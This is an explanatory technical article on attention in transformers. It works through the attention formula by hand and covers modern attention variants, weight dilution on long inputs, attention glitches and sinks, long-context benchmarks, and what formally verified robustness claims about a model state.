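# Attention mechanisms in neural networks: reliability, verification and interpretability

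## How an attention layer computes its output

Attention is a neural network operation that moves information between the parts of an input, such as the words in a sentence or the patches of an image. For each part, it computes a set of weights over the other parts and takes a weighted average of their contents. It is the central component of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models and many systems that process images, sound and scientific data. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists medicine, autonomous driving and nuclear science among the fields that now use transformers, and argues that these models have spread faster than anyone's ability to explain or guarantee their behaviour.

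An engineer who wants a guarantee about an attention layer has to bound what it can do on untested inputs. Someone who wants an explanation often starts with the attention weights, because they look like a record of what the model used. How well either succeeds depends a good deal on the layer's arithmetic.

### Origins in machine translation

Computer vision researchers had earlier proposed networks that process only selected regions of their input, but Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, note that most accounts start the present mechanism with translation. Neural translation systems at the time often used one network to compress the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector and a second network to produce the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning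 to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the single vector was a bottleneck. Their model instead computed a new set of weights over the whole source sentence before producing each word. It matched the best phrase-based system of the day on English-to-French translation. They also reported that the weights agreed well with their intuition about which words correspond, so people have treated attention weights as an explanation since the mechanism was introduced.

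Those systems still relied on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrence, kept the attention, and named the result the transformer. Attention connects any two positions in one step, however far apart, and a computer can process all positions in parallel. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was more than two points above the previous best. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length.

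### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. For text, these are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. For images, the tokens are small square patches. The model then turns each token into a vector. It looks up text tokens in a learned table and multiplies the pixel values of image patches by a learned matrix.

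The attention formula doesn't include token order, so the model needs a separate source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. Most current language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens.

From here on every position has a running vector, 512 numbers wide in the base model of 2017. Each attention or feed-forward layer takes the running vectors as input, computes something, and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, one row per position. If $h_1, \dots, h_H$ are the attention heads of one layer and $m$ is the feed-forward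 layer after them, then, leaving normalisation aside for the moment,

$$X' = X + \sum_{j=1}^{H} h_j(X), \qquad X'' = X' + m(X').$$

Because the final vector is a sum of the outputs of the model's components, researchers can ask how much a single head contributed to it. Much of the later work on tracing a model's decisions starts from this sum.

### One head, worked by hand

An attention head multiplies the stream vector at each position by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce a query, a key and a value. The names come from database lookup: the query represents the information sought at a position, the key is what queries are matched against, and the value is what the head reads from the position. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what all three encode.

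The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of these vectors. The softmax function exponentiates the scores of one query and divides each by their sum, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

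$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Suppose $d_k = 4$ and a query's dot products with the keys of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. Each value in this example is a single number to keep the sum short.

| Token | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
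| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
| Sum | | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | **0.575** |

The output is 0.575. Token 3 has a score of zero but still gets nine per cent of the weight, because softmax gives every finite score a positive weight. Sparsemax, a less common substitute, can return weights of exactly zero. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the softmax weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

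Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the model trainable. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. At $d_k = 64$ the typical dot product is therefore around 8 in size, and without the division softmax would put almost all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that softmax's gradients are then so small that training stalls. Even in the small example, omitting the division would concentrate the weights more on one token, giving 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

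A language model that generates text also needs a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. If token 3 came after the query's position, the first two tokens would get weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the output would rise to 0.731. The mask lets a model train on every position of a text at once while each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

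### Several heads, and two circuits in each

A single weighted average blends information from different positions, so Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer. Each head had its own matrices and used queries, keys and values of length 64. The researchers concatenated the eight outputs into a vector of length 512 and multiplied it by an output matrix $W_O$. The same calculation can be written as a sum by splitting $W_O$ into eight blocks of 64 rows, one for each head. Each head then multiplies its output by its block and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues use this second form because it lets them study one head at a time.

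Substituting $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$ into the formula, and writing $M$ for the mask and $W_O^h$ for the head's block of the output matrix, gives

$$h(X) = A\,X\,W_{OV}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\,W_{QK}\,X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right),$$

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O^{h}.$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern, with one row of weights for each position. The head's QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, takes the stream vectors of two positions and returns their score before scaling, which determines where the head attends. Its OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, takes the vector at the attended position and returns what the head adds at the query's position. Both circuits are 512 by 512 matrices in the base model, but each has rank at most 64 because it is the product of two thin matrices. A head can therefore compare and move only a small part of what the stream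 contains.

Suppose a head helps a model close brackets in program code. Its QK circuit would give a high score to the most recent unclosed bracket, and its OV circuit would add a vector that makes the matching closing bracket more likely as the next token. Either circuit can fail while the other works. For example, the head may attend to the right bracket but add the wrong vector, and a plot of the attention pattern would not show the error.

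The split also shows that queries and keys have meaning only in relation to each other. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves every score unchanged. Rotary encoding complicates this a little, because it puts a distance-dependent rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{\top}$, giving the head a slightly different QK circuit for every distance.

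### The remaining parts, and how text comes out

After the heads comes a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward layers then transform the vector at each position separately. In the base model, each feed-forward layer expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero and maps the result back to 512.

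Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a usable range. It subtracts from a vector the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ (a small constant guards against division by zero), and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Before its scale and shift, layer normalisation turns both (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12) into roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It discards the vector's overall size and divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream after every addition. Most later language models normalise only the copy that a layer takes as its input, which leaves the stream itself a plain sum. Even then, the last normalisation before the output rescales every contribution by a factor that depends on all the others, so the contributions of separate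 heads don't add up quite as simply as the equations above suggest.

At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this several hundred times to write a page. Because the mask prevents later tokens from changing anything at earlier positions, the program can store the earlier positions' keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them at each step.

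### How attention differs from an ordinary layer

Three properties of this calculation account for most of the difficulty in proving or explaining what a transformer does.

An attention layer computes its mixing matrix $A$ from the input. A feed-forward layer applies the same matrices to every input, and anyone with the trained model can inspect them. By contrast, $A$ exists only when the model runs on a particular text, and changing one word can alter all of it. An attention pattern therefore describes one head on one input. Claims about what a head does in general need evidence from its circuits or from many inputs.

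Every weight depends on every score in its row, because the softmax divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores. If the third score in the worked example rises from 0 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, the weights become 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, and the output drops from 0.575 to 0. Token 1 loses more than a third of its weight, although neither its key nor the query has changed. Bounding the weights one at a time therefore loses some precision, and a token's weight can fall even when nothing about that token has changed.

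An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which both vary with the input. In an ordinary layer, one factor is a trained constant, so a given change in the input always has the same effect on the product. In attention, the effect depends on the other factor. If an entry of the key rises by 0.5, the dot product rises by 1.5 when the matching entry of the query is 3, and falls by 1.5 when it is −3. The head multiplies two varying quantities again when it applies the attention weights to the values. Methods that work well on ordinary layers rely on those layers being linear apart from a kink at zero, and these products don't have that simple shape.

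### What current models change

The original formula requires a lot of computation on long inputs. For a text of 100,000 tokens, each head scores about five billion pairs of positions, even with the causal mask. The KV cache also grows with the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, each with 64 heads of width 128 (an invented but realistic size), would store 98 billion numbers for that text, or nearly 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most recent changes to attention are attempts to reduce either the computation or the memory. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these changes and records which ones appear in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

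| Variant | What changes in the formula | A model of 2026 that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Several heads share one $W_K$ and one $W_V$ | K2-Horizon, throughout |
| Latent attention | Keys and values come from one short stored vector per token | Kimi K3, one layer in four |
| Sliding window | The softmax covers only the most recent tokens | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 60 of 70 layers |
| Selected-token sparse attention | The softmax covers only tokens that a separate scorer ranks highest | GLM-5.3 |
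| Linear attention | A running matrix replaces the softmax and the list of keys and values | Qwen3.8-27B, three layers in four |

Grouped-query attention changes the computation the least. Each head keeps its own query, and the softmax still runs over every earlier token. In the invented example, using eight sets of keys and values instead of 64 shrinks the cache to about 25 gigabytes. Heads in the same group share a key matrix but have different query matrices, so their QK circuits still differ.

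Latent attention stores one short vector $c_i$ for each token and uses further matrices to compute every head's keys and values from it. If $k_i = c_i W_{UK}$, the score before scaling is $x_t W_Q W_{UK}^{\top} c_i^{\top}$, so the program can multiply $W_Q$ and $W_{UK}^{\top}$ in advance and get the score without computing the keys. Rotary encoding would prevent this because it puts a rotation between the two matrices. Models with latent attention therefore encode position in a small separate part of the key.

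A sliding window restricts the sum to a fixed number of recent tokens, so older tokens get a weight of exactly zero in that layer. Information from those tokens can still reach the current one indirectly through other layers, including successive sliding-window layers that each carry it further forward.

In selected-token attention, the restriction depends on content. In the version that DeepSeek introduced and GLM-5.3 also uses, a small extra network, the indexer, uses little compute to score the relevance of every earlier token. The layer keeps the highest-ranked tokens and applies the ordinary softmax to them alone. The indexer learns by imitating the main attention weights, and its own scores are not used in the average. Unlike in the original formula, a token's weight can jump to zero as an input changes gradually, because the token can fall out of the selected set. MiniMax-M3 selects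 whole blocks of neighbouring tokens in 57 of its 60 layers. DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of tokens into single entries before it scores them, so a weight in those layers belongs to a group and cannot be traced to a single token.

Linear attention gives up the softmax. In its simplest form it replaces the exponential of the dot product with a product $\phi(q)\phi(k)^{\top}$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function. The sum over earlier tokens then factorises:

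$$\sum_{i \le t} \phi(q_t)\,\phi(k_i)^{\top} v_i = \phi(q_t)\,S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t .$$

The model needs to keep only the matrix $S_t$, whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Gated DeltaNet, the version in the Qwen models, also decays the matrix at a rate that depends on the input, and corrects the value stored under a key before writing a new one. Every earlier token may have affected $S_t$, but the layer can no longer access any of them individually.

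Most developers who use linear layers therefore keep some attention layers as well. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares such mixtures with a plain transformer at sizes up to one billion parameters. Its scores fall as the models grow, so lower is better. At the largest size, a model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer scored 0.604 on mathematics, 0.488 on code and 0.914 on question answering, while the transformer scored 0.622, 0.492 and 0.933. The differences between these small models are slight. A model with no attention layers scored close to both (0.624, 0.485 and 0.921), which suggests that such averages are a poor measure of the exact lookup of single tokens that attention layers are meant to provide.

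Models that combine different kinds of layer have quickly become common. Tan and colleagues count 17 among 27 releases from 2026, against 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025 and none of 6 in 2022 and 2023. They chose the releases by hand and could include only models with published designs, so the proportions are rough. They also examined eleven of the strongest open-weight models of September 2026 and found that only K2-Horizon still applies softmax to every earlier token in every layer. This has not obviously hurt its performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), its developers' own report, ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most coding tests and most tests of multi-step tool use.

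All eleven models retain some layers that retrieve individual tokens or small groups of tokens, but in five models about three-quarters of the layers are linear. Inspecting the attention patterns of Qwen3.8-27B shows the attention weights for only a quarter of its layers, and a bound derived for softmax attention applies only to those layers.

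## Why attention weakens on long inputs

At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 across all the tokens that position can attend to. In a longer text, more tokens share this weight, so a token that matters has to score further above the rest to keep the same share. Researchers call this dilution or dispersion. It follows directly from the attention formula and is one of several reasons why language models do worse on long inputs. The other reasons depend on how a model was trained and how it encodes position, and experiments often don't separate them.

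Suppose one key scores $D$ higher than each of $n-1$ competitors, which all tie. Setting the competitors' common score to zero doesn't affect the weights. Each competitor then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax's denominator and the favoured key adds $e^D$, which gives the favoured key a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad D = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

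| Tokens ($n$) | Weight when $D = 5$ | $D$ needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

A score gap of 5 is already large, since it gives the favoured key 148 times the weight of any single competitor. That key gets most of the weight against 99 competitors, but less than two per cent against 9,999. However, the gap needed to keep the same share grows only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase, so a model that could widen the gap a little as texts got longer would avoid this problem.

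A small weight on the favoured token can be harmless. If the competitors' values are zero or cancel out, the head outputs a scaled-down copy of the right value, which later layers can amplify. But if the favoured token has a value of 1 and the 9,999 others average −0.02, the favoured token contributes 0.015 and the others together contribute −0.020, so the output has the wrong sign. The formula also assumes that all competitors score equally. In real text their scores differ, and a longer text is more likely to contain an irrelevant token that scores nearly as high as the right one.

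### What the theorems prove

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one symbol of an $n$-symbol input, other than the last, changes the model's vector at the final position by at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof applies to softmax transformers with a fixed number of layers, fixed parameters and Lipschitz feed-forward layers, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Every attention score then lies between $-A$ and $A$, where $A$ does not depend on the input length, so no attention weight can exceed $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. The vector at the changed position may change a lot, but every other position attends to it with a weight of order $1/n$, so the vectors at those positions change only by that order. A fixed number of further layers cannot raise the order of this change.

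The result matters most for tasks in which a single symbol decides the answer. One of Hahn's examples is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit reverses the answer but barely changes the transformer's output on a long string, so the model's predictions approach chance as the string gets longer. His other example is a language of correctly nested round and square brackets, where the model's loss stays a fixed amount above the best possible. A recurrent network can avoid the problem with parity by flipping one stored bit each time it reads a 1.

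However, the theorem limits a softmax model's confidence, not its accuracy. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 is still right. Hahn could prove that errors must occur only for hard attention, where a head reads only from the highest-scoring token. He explains that proving the same for softmax attention would settle a long-open problem in computational complexity. The bound on a single weight also excludes nothing until the input is longer than $e^{2A}$ tokens, which is about 22,000 if scores range from −5 to 5. He also points out that, for any maximum input length, someone can construct a transformer that is perfect up to that length.

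Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that a transformer can be accurate on long inputs even when its confidence is low. They set the parameters of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it recognises parity at any length, and confirmed perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits. They also built a transformer for an easier task, deciding whether a string starts with a 1. Its deciding head gives the first symbol exactly the weight $w$ in the formula above, and the model's final score is half of that weight, positive or negative depending on the answer. With a gap of 5 and 10,000 positions, the model is correct every time but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.502.

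They found two ways to restore the confidence. The first is layer normalisation, which can enlarge any margin, however small, to a standard size. This works fully only if the small constant in its denominator is zero, but practical implementations keep the constant, so Hahn's limit still applies to them. The second is to multiply every attention score by $\log n$. A key that was ahead by 1 is then ahead by $\log n$, contributes $n$ to the denominator, and gets a weight of $n/(2n-1)$, slightly more than half at any length. If the multiplier in the table's example is set to 1 at 100 tokens, it is 2 at 10,000 tokens, so the gap of 5 becomes 10 and the weight is 0.69 instead of 0.015.

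Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn parity under any settings they tried. Transformers did learn the first-symbol task, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The table suggests that training widens the gap only until it is enough for the longest training strings, because nothing rewards widening it further. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ completely fixed the problem on the first-symbol task for every training length.

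The scaling helped much less in real translation. It raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4 for an English-to-Vietnamese system trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. The same system trained and tested on all lengths scored about 32.5 with or without the scaling. These scores are not directly comparable, because the short-sentence system had only a third as much training text and a harder test. Still, dilution seems to explain only a small part of that system's low score.

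Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a limit on the attention weights themselves. Let $\delta$ be the spread of a head's scores, the difference between the highest and the lowest, and let $\theta$ be the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax and equals 1 in ordinary attention. Then every weight $\alpha_k$ satisfies

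$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

If the spread stays bounded while $n$ grows, every weight shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$. Their main theorem shows that the spread does stay bounded in a transformer whose inputs come from a finite set, whose layers are continuous, and whose heads attend to all tokens at a temperature above zero. Finitely many input vectors fit in a closed, bounded region. Continuous feed-forward layers map such a region to another one, and attention takes weighted averages, which cannot leave the region that contains the values. Queries, keys and their dot products are therefore bounded however long the text is. Rotary encoding doesn't change this, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged.

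How soon this limit matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's small open-weight models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured average spreads of 5.69 and 5.82. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give no token more than about seven per cent of its weight. But spreads vary widely between heads. The largest was 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger one, and with a spread of 14.78 the upper bound has no effect until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore restricts a typical head at everyday lengths, but restricts the sharpest heads only at far greater lengths. A head with a small spread may also serve to average over many tokens, in which case dispersal does no harm.

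The same researchers trained a one-head model to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report one of its features, then tested it on bigger sets. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on 16 items, 89.7 on 128, 53.8 on 1,024 and 12.4 on 16,384. The attention weights flattened visibly as the sets grew. Dilution cannot account for the whole decline, because when more items come from the same distribution, the largest and second-largest lie closer together, and the scores have to distinguish smaller differences. The wrong item sometimes has the highest score, so the researchers warn against setting the temperature to zero in a trained model. They instead lower the temperature when the weights are spread out, a method they describe as ad hoc. This raised accuracy to 57.7 per cent on 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent on 16,384.

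Several of the newer attention layers don't meet the theorem's conditions. Sliding-window and selected-token attention both limit the number of competitors. If a selector keeps 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, a gap of 5 gives the right token a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.0015, provided the selector kept it. Linear attention has no softmax, but Veličković and colleagues caution that unnormalised methods make it harder to rank items meaningfully.

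### Attention glitches

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tests how well trained transformers remember one bit, a task that needs sharp attention. In the flip-flop task, a string consists of instructions (write, ignore or read), each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a read, the correct bit is the one that followed the most recent write. For example, the string "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read" must continue with 0. A single attention head can look up the answer in principle, and a two-layer transformer can do the whole task.

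All the strings had 512 symbols. In the training strings, 80 per cent of the freely chosen instructions were "ignore", 10 per cent were "write" and 10 per cent were "read". The test strings were of two rarer kinds, sparse and dense. In sparse strings, 98 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", so the last "write" was typically around a hundred instructions back. In dense strings, only 10 per cent were "ignore", which left many outdated writes close to the right one. The baseline transformer had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. The comparison model was a one-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network from the 1990s.

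The LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth as much training as the transformers. The transformers could appear perfect on new strings like those in training, but they made scattered errors on both sparse and dense strings. Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches. The error rate varied widely with the random starting point, and even between checkpoints of the same run. Language models with around ten billion parameters made similar rare errors when prompted with flip-flop tasks written as ordinary text, more often on longer strings.

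The researchers trained 10,625 transformers in search of a cure.

| Remedy | Effect on glitches |
|---|---|
| Training on sparse and dense strings too | By far the best; 6 of 25 runs had no detected error |
| More data of the original kind, longer training, larger models | Helps, but by orders of magnitude less |
| A training penalty for spread-out attention | Up to about ten times fewer errors; never reliably none |
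| Heavy dropout on the token vectors (zeroing random entries in training) | Among the strongest remedies on sparse strings |
| Fixed instead of learned position vectors | The most helpful change on dense strings |

These results separate some of the causes. The test strings were no longer than the training strings, so the number of tokens sharing the softmax had not grown. Dilution can still contribute on sparse strings, where more irrelevant tokens lie between the write and the read, but it poorly explains errors on dense strings, where the correct write is usually two or three instructions away. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that even hard attention can select the wrong position unless the parameters satisfy an exact condition on how they combine content with position. This happened in their trained models, where some heads trained with the penalty for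 spread-out attention attended sharply to a single, incorrect write.

Broader training data nearly removed the glitches without any change to the softmax. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, but the original training data did not fully determine it. The LSTM made no errors, but the test only required it to remember one recent bit, which recurrent networks do well. It would have more trouble if it had to recall any one of ten thousand earlier bits.

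The researchers suspect that glitches cause some of the errors in which a language model contradicts its input text. They say that they have not tested this, and that the hypothesis is difficult even to state precisely for a large model. A flip-flop string has one correct answer, which can be found in only one place, whereas a document usually repeats itself and gives the model several routes to an answer. This repetition could hide a glitch or make it harder to trace.

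### Attention sinks and gates

Trained models often give a large part of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention weight in an ordinary transformer, averaged across layers, and 83 per cent in layer 21.

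The usual explanation again starts from the normalisation, which makes a head distribute a full unit of weight even when no token is relevant. Spreading the weight evenly would add the average of the whole text to the residual stream. Sending it to one token whose value vector is close to zero does less damage. The first token is well suited to this because, under the causal mask, it is the only token that every position can attend to. The brightest token in a heat map of attention weights may therefore contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

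For a sink to receive a weight of 0.83 over 4,096 tokens, the length of these models' training texts, its score must be 9.9 higher than those of the other tokens, assuming those are equal. Training can evidently produce gaps of that size when they are useful, despite dilution. It is harder for heads to produce them for the right token on texts unlike those in the training data.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, gave the heads another way to do nothing. They multiply the output $y_t$ of a head at position $t$ by a gate computed from the stream vector $x_t$ at the same position:

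$$y_t' = y_t \odot \sigma(x_t W_\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1, and when all the entries are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing. With the gate, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and its share in layer 21 fell from 83 to 4 per cent. This supports the explanation that sinks absorb surplus attention, since the sink largely disappeared once the gate could reduce a head's contribution instead.

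The team compared more than 30 variants, using models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token, and smaller models with 1.7 billion. In the larger models, the best gate reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. Ordinary models given at least as many extra parameters, or close to it, got no lower than 5.95. A version with only one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79. Gating also made training more stable. In one comparison at a high learning rate, the ordinary model broke down while the gated one trained normally.

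On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracing tasks at adjustable lengths, the gated models scored over ten points higher when extended to longer inputs. The gate multiplies a head's finished weighted average, so it shrinks the contributions of relevant and irrelevant tokens by the same factor. The gain therefore cannot come from undoing dilution inside a head. The gate could help indirectly, for instance by suppressing heads whose output contains nothing relevant and would otherwise add noise for later layers.

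Gating can make heads harder to study through their circuits. An ordinary head's OV circuit is the fixed product $W_V W_O^h$. A gate with a separate value for each entry puts an input-dependent diagonal matrix between the two factors, so what the head writes after reading a token depends on the query position. With one gate value per head, only the size of the output varies.

### Tests on long documents

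The best-known demonstration that language models neglect parts of a long input is *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a series of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document with the answer was near the beginning or end and dropped when it was in the middle. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than when it answered without any documents.

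Dilution doesn't predict this pattern. The formula depends on the number of competing tokens and the score gap, but not on the token's position, so for a fixed set of documents it gives the token the same weight wherever it appears. A difference between the middle and the ends must come from something that treats positions differently. Position encodings can favour nearby tokens. Under the causal mask, early tokens have more later positions through which their content can spread. Training data may also contribute, since the beginning and end of a document are often the most informative. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show which of these causes are responsible.

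Later models became very good at finding a planted sentence that shares words with the question, which made such tests too easy. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the shared words. For example, a text might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the relevant sentence. Of 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

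That result fits dilution fairly well, because a key that matches only by association probably outscores its competitors by less than a word-for-word match does, and a shorter input is enough to cancel a smaller lead. But it also fits other explanations. For example, the model may fail to make the association when the text is full of distractions, and no change to the softmax would fix that.

Newer models cope with much longer texts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about three-quarters on a test with a million tokens, where its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored less than a fifth. The test hides eight nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one, so the model can't find the right one just by matching words. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it doesn't publish the models' architecture, so the improvement could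 come from a different form of attention, from training on longer texts, or from both.

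## What a verified claim about a transformer states

The flip-flop transformers could appear perfect on new strings like those in their training data and still make errors on rarer ones. Testing means running a model on chosen inputs and checking the results. It shows whether the model is correct on those inputs and, if the tester drew them at random from the inputs the model will receive in use, gives a statistical estimate for the rest. Verification means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested ones.

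Testing is enough for many purposes, but it becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take assurance to mean a justified claim that the failure rate will stay below some bound, such as one in a million uses. About three million consecutive tests without a failure would support that bound with 95 per cent confidence, provided the tests resemble actual use. Safety-critical control systems typically need fewer than one failure in a billion uses, which would take about three billion such tests. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, so even that many tests would provide little evidence about deliberate misuse.

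### The parts of a claim

A verified claim has four parts: a model, a set of inputs, a property and the arithmetic in which the proof holds. These can differ greatly between studies. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) certifies small classifiers of handwritten digits. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) certifies single attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

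| Part | Digit classifier | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A small image transformer with fixed weights | One head of GPT-2 small, at one query position |
| Input set | Every image within, say, 0.02 of a test image at every pixel | A ball around each vector that the head reads |
| Property | The correct digit keeps the highest score | The head's output along one chosen direction stays below a number $r$ |
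| Arithmetic | Proof in real numbers, computation in ordinary floating point | Double precision, with an allowance for solver and rounding errors |

The claim about the head bounds what the head adds to the residual stream, but doesn't cover what the later layers of GPT-2 do with that addition. Training the model further or storing its weights in fewer bits produces a different model, to which the old certificate doesn't apply.

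The model also has to include everything between the user's text and the first layer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a comparison of outputs on different processors. The template that wraps each message to Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so prompts meant to be identical differed whenever an experiment ran past midnight. Because of the date change alone, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts appeared to give different outputs on different hardware.

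### Local robustness, with one image

Most verified claims about neural networks concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the model's answer. Let $x_0$ be an image with the correct label $y$, let $f_k(x)$ be the model's score for label $k$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change allowed at any pixel. The claim is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x) > 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

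Suppose a classifier that tells zeros from ones gives an image of a zero a score of 4.1 for zero and 1.3 for one, so the margin $m(x_0)$ is 2.8. The image has 28 by 28 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ allows each pixel to change by up to five steps. Even a black pixel, which can only get brighter, can take six values, so the set contains more than $10^{600}$ images, too many to test one by one.

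A verifier computes a number $L$ that no margin in the set can fall below. If $L$ is 0.9, the claim is proved, but if $L$ is −0.4, the question stays open because the true minimum may still be positive. Searching for images with low margins gives an upper limit on the true minimum. If $L$ is −0.4 and the lowest margin found is 0.6, the true minimum lies between −0.4 and 0.6.

An uncertified image may still be robust. For classifiers of this kind that divide the image into 16 patches, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi raised the share of certified images from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ by computing a better bound, without changing the classifiers. These percentages count only test images that the classifier labelled correctly, and each certificate covers only a small box around its image.

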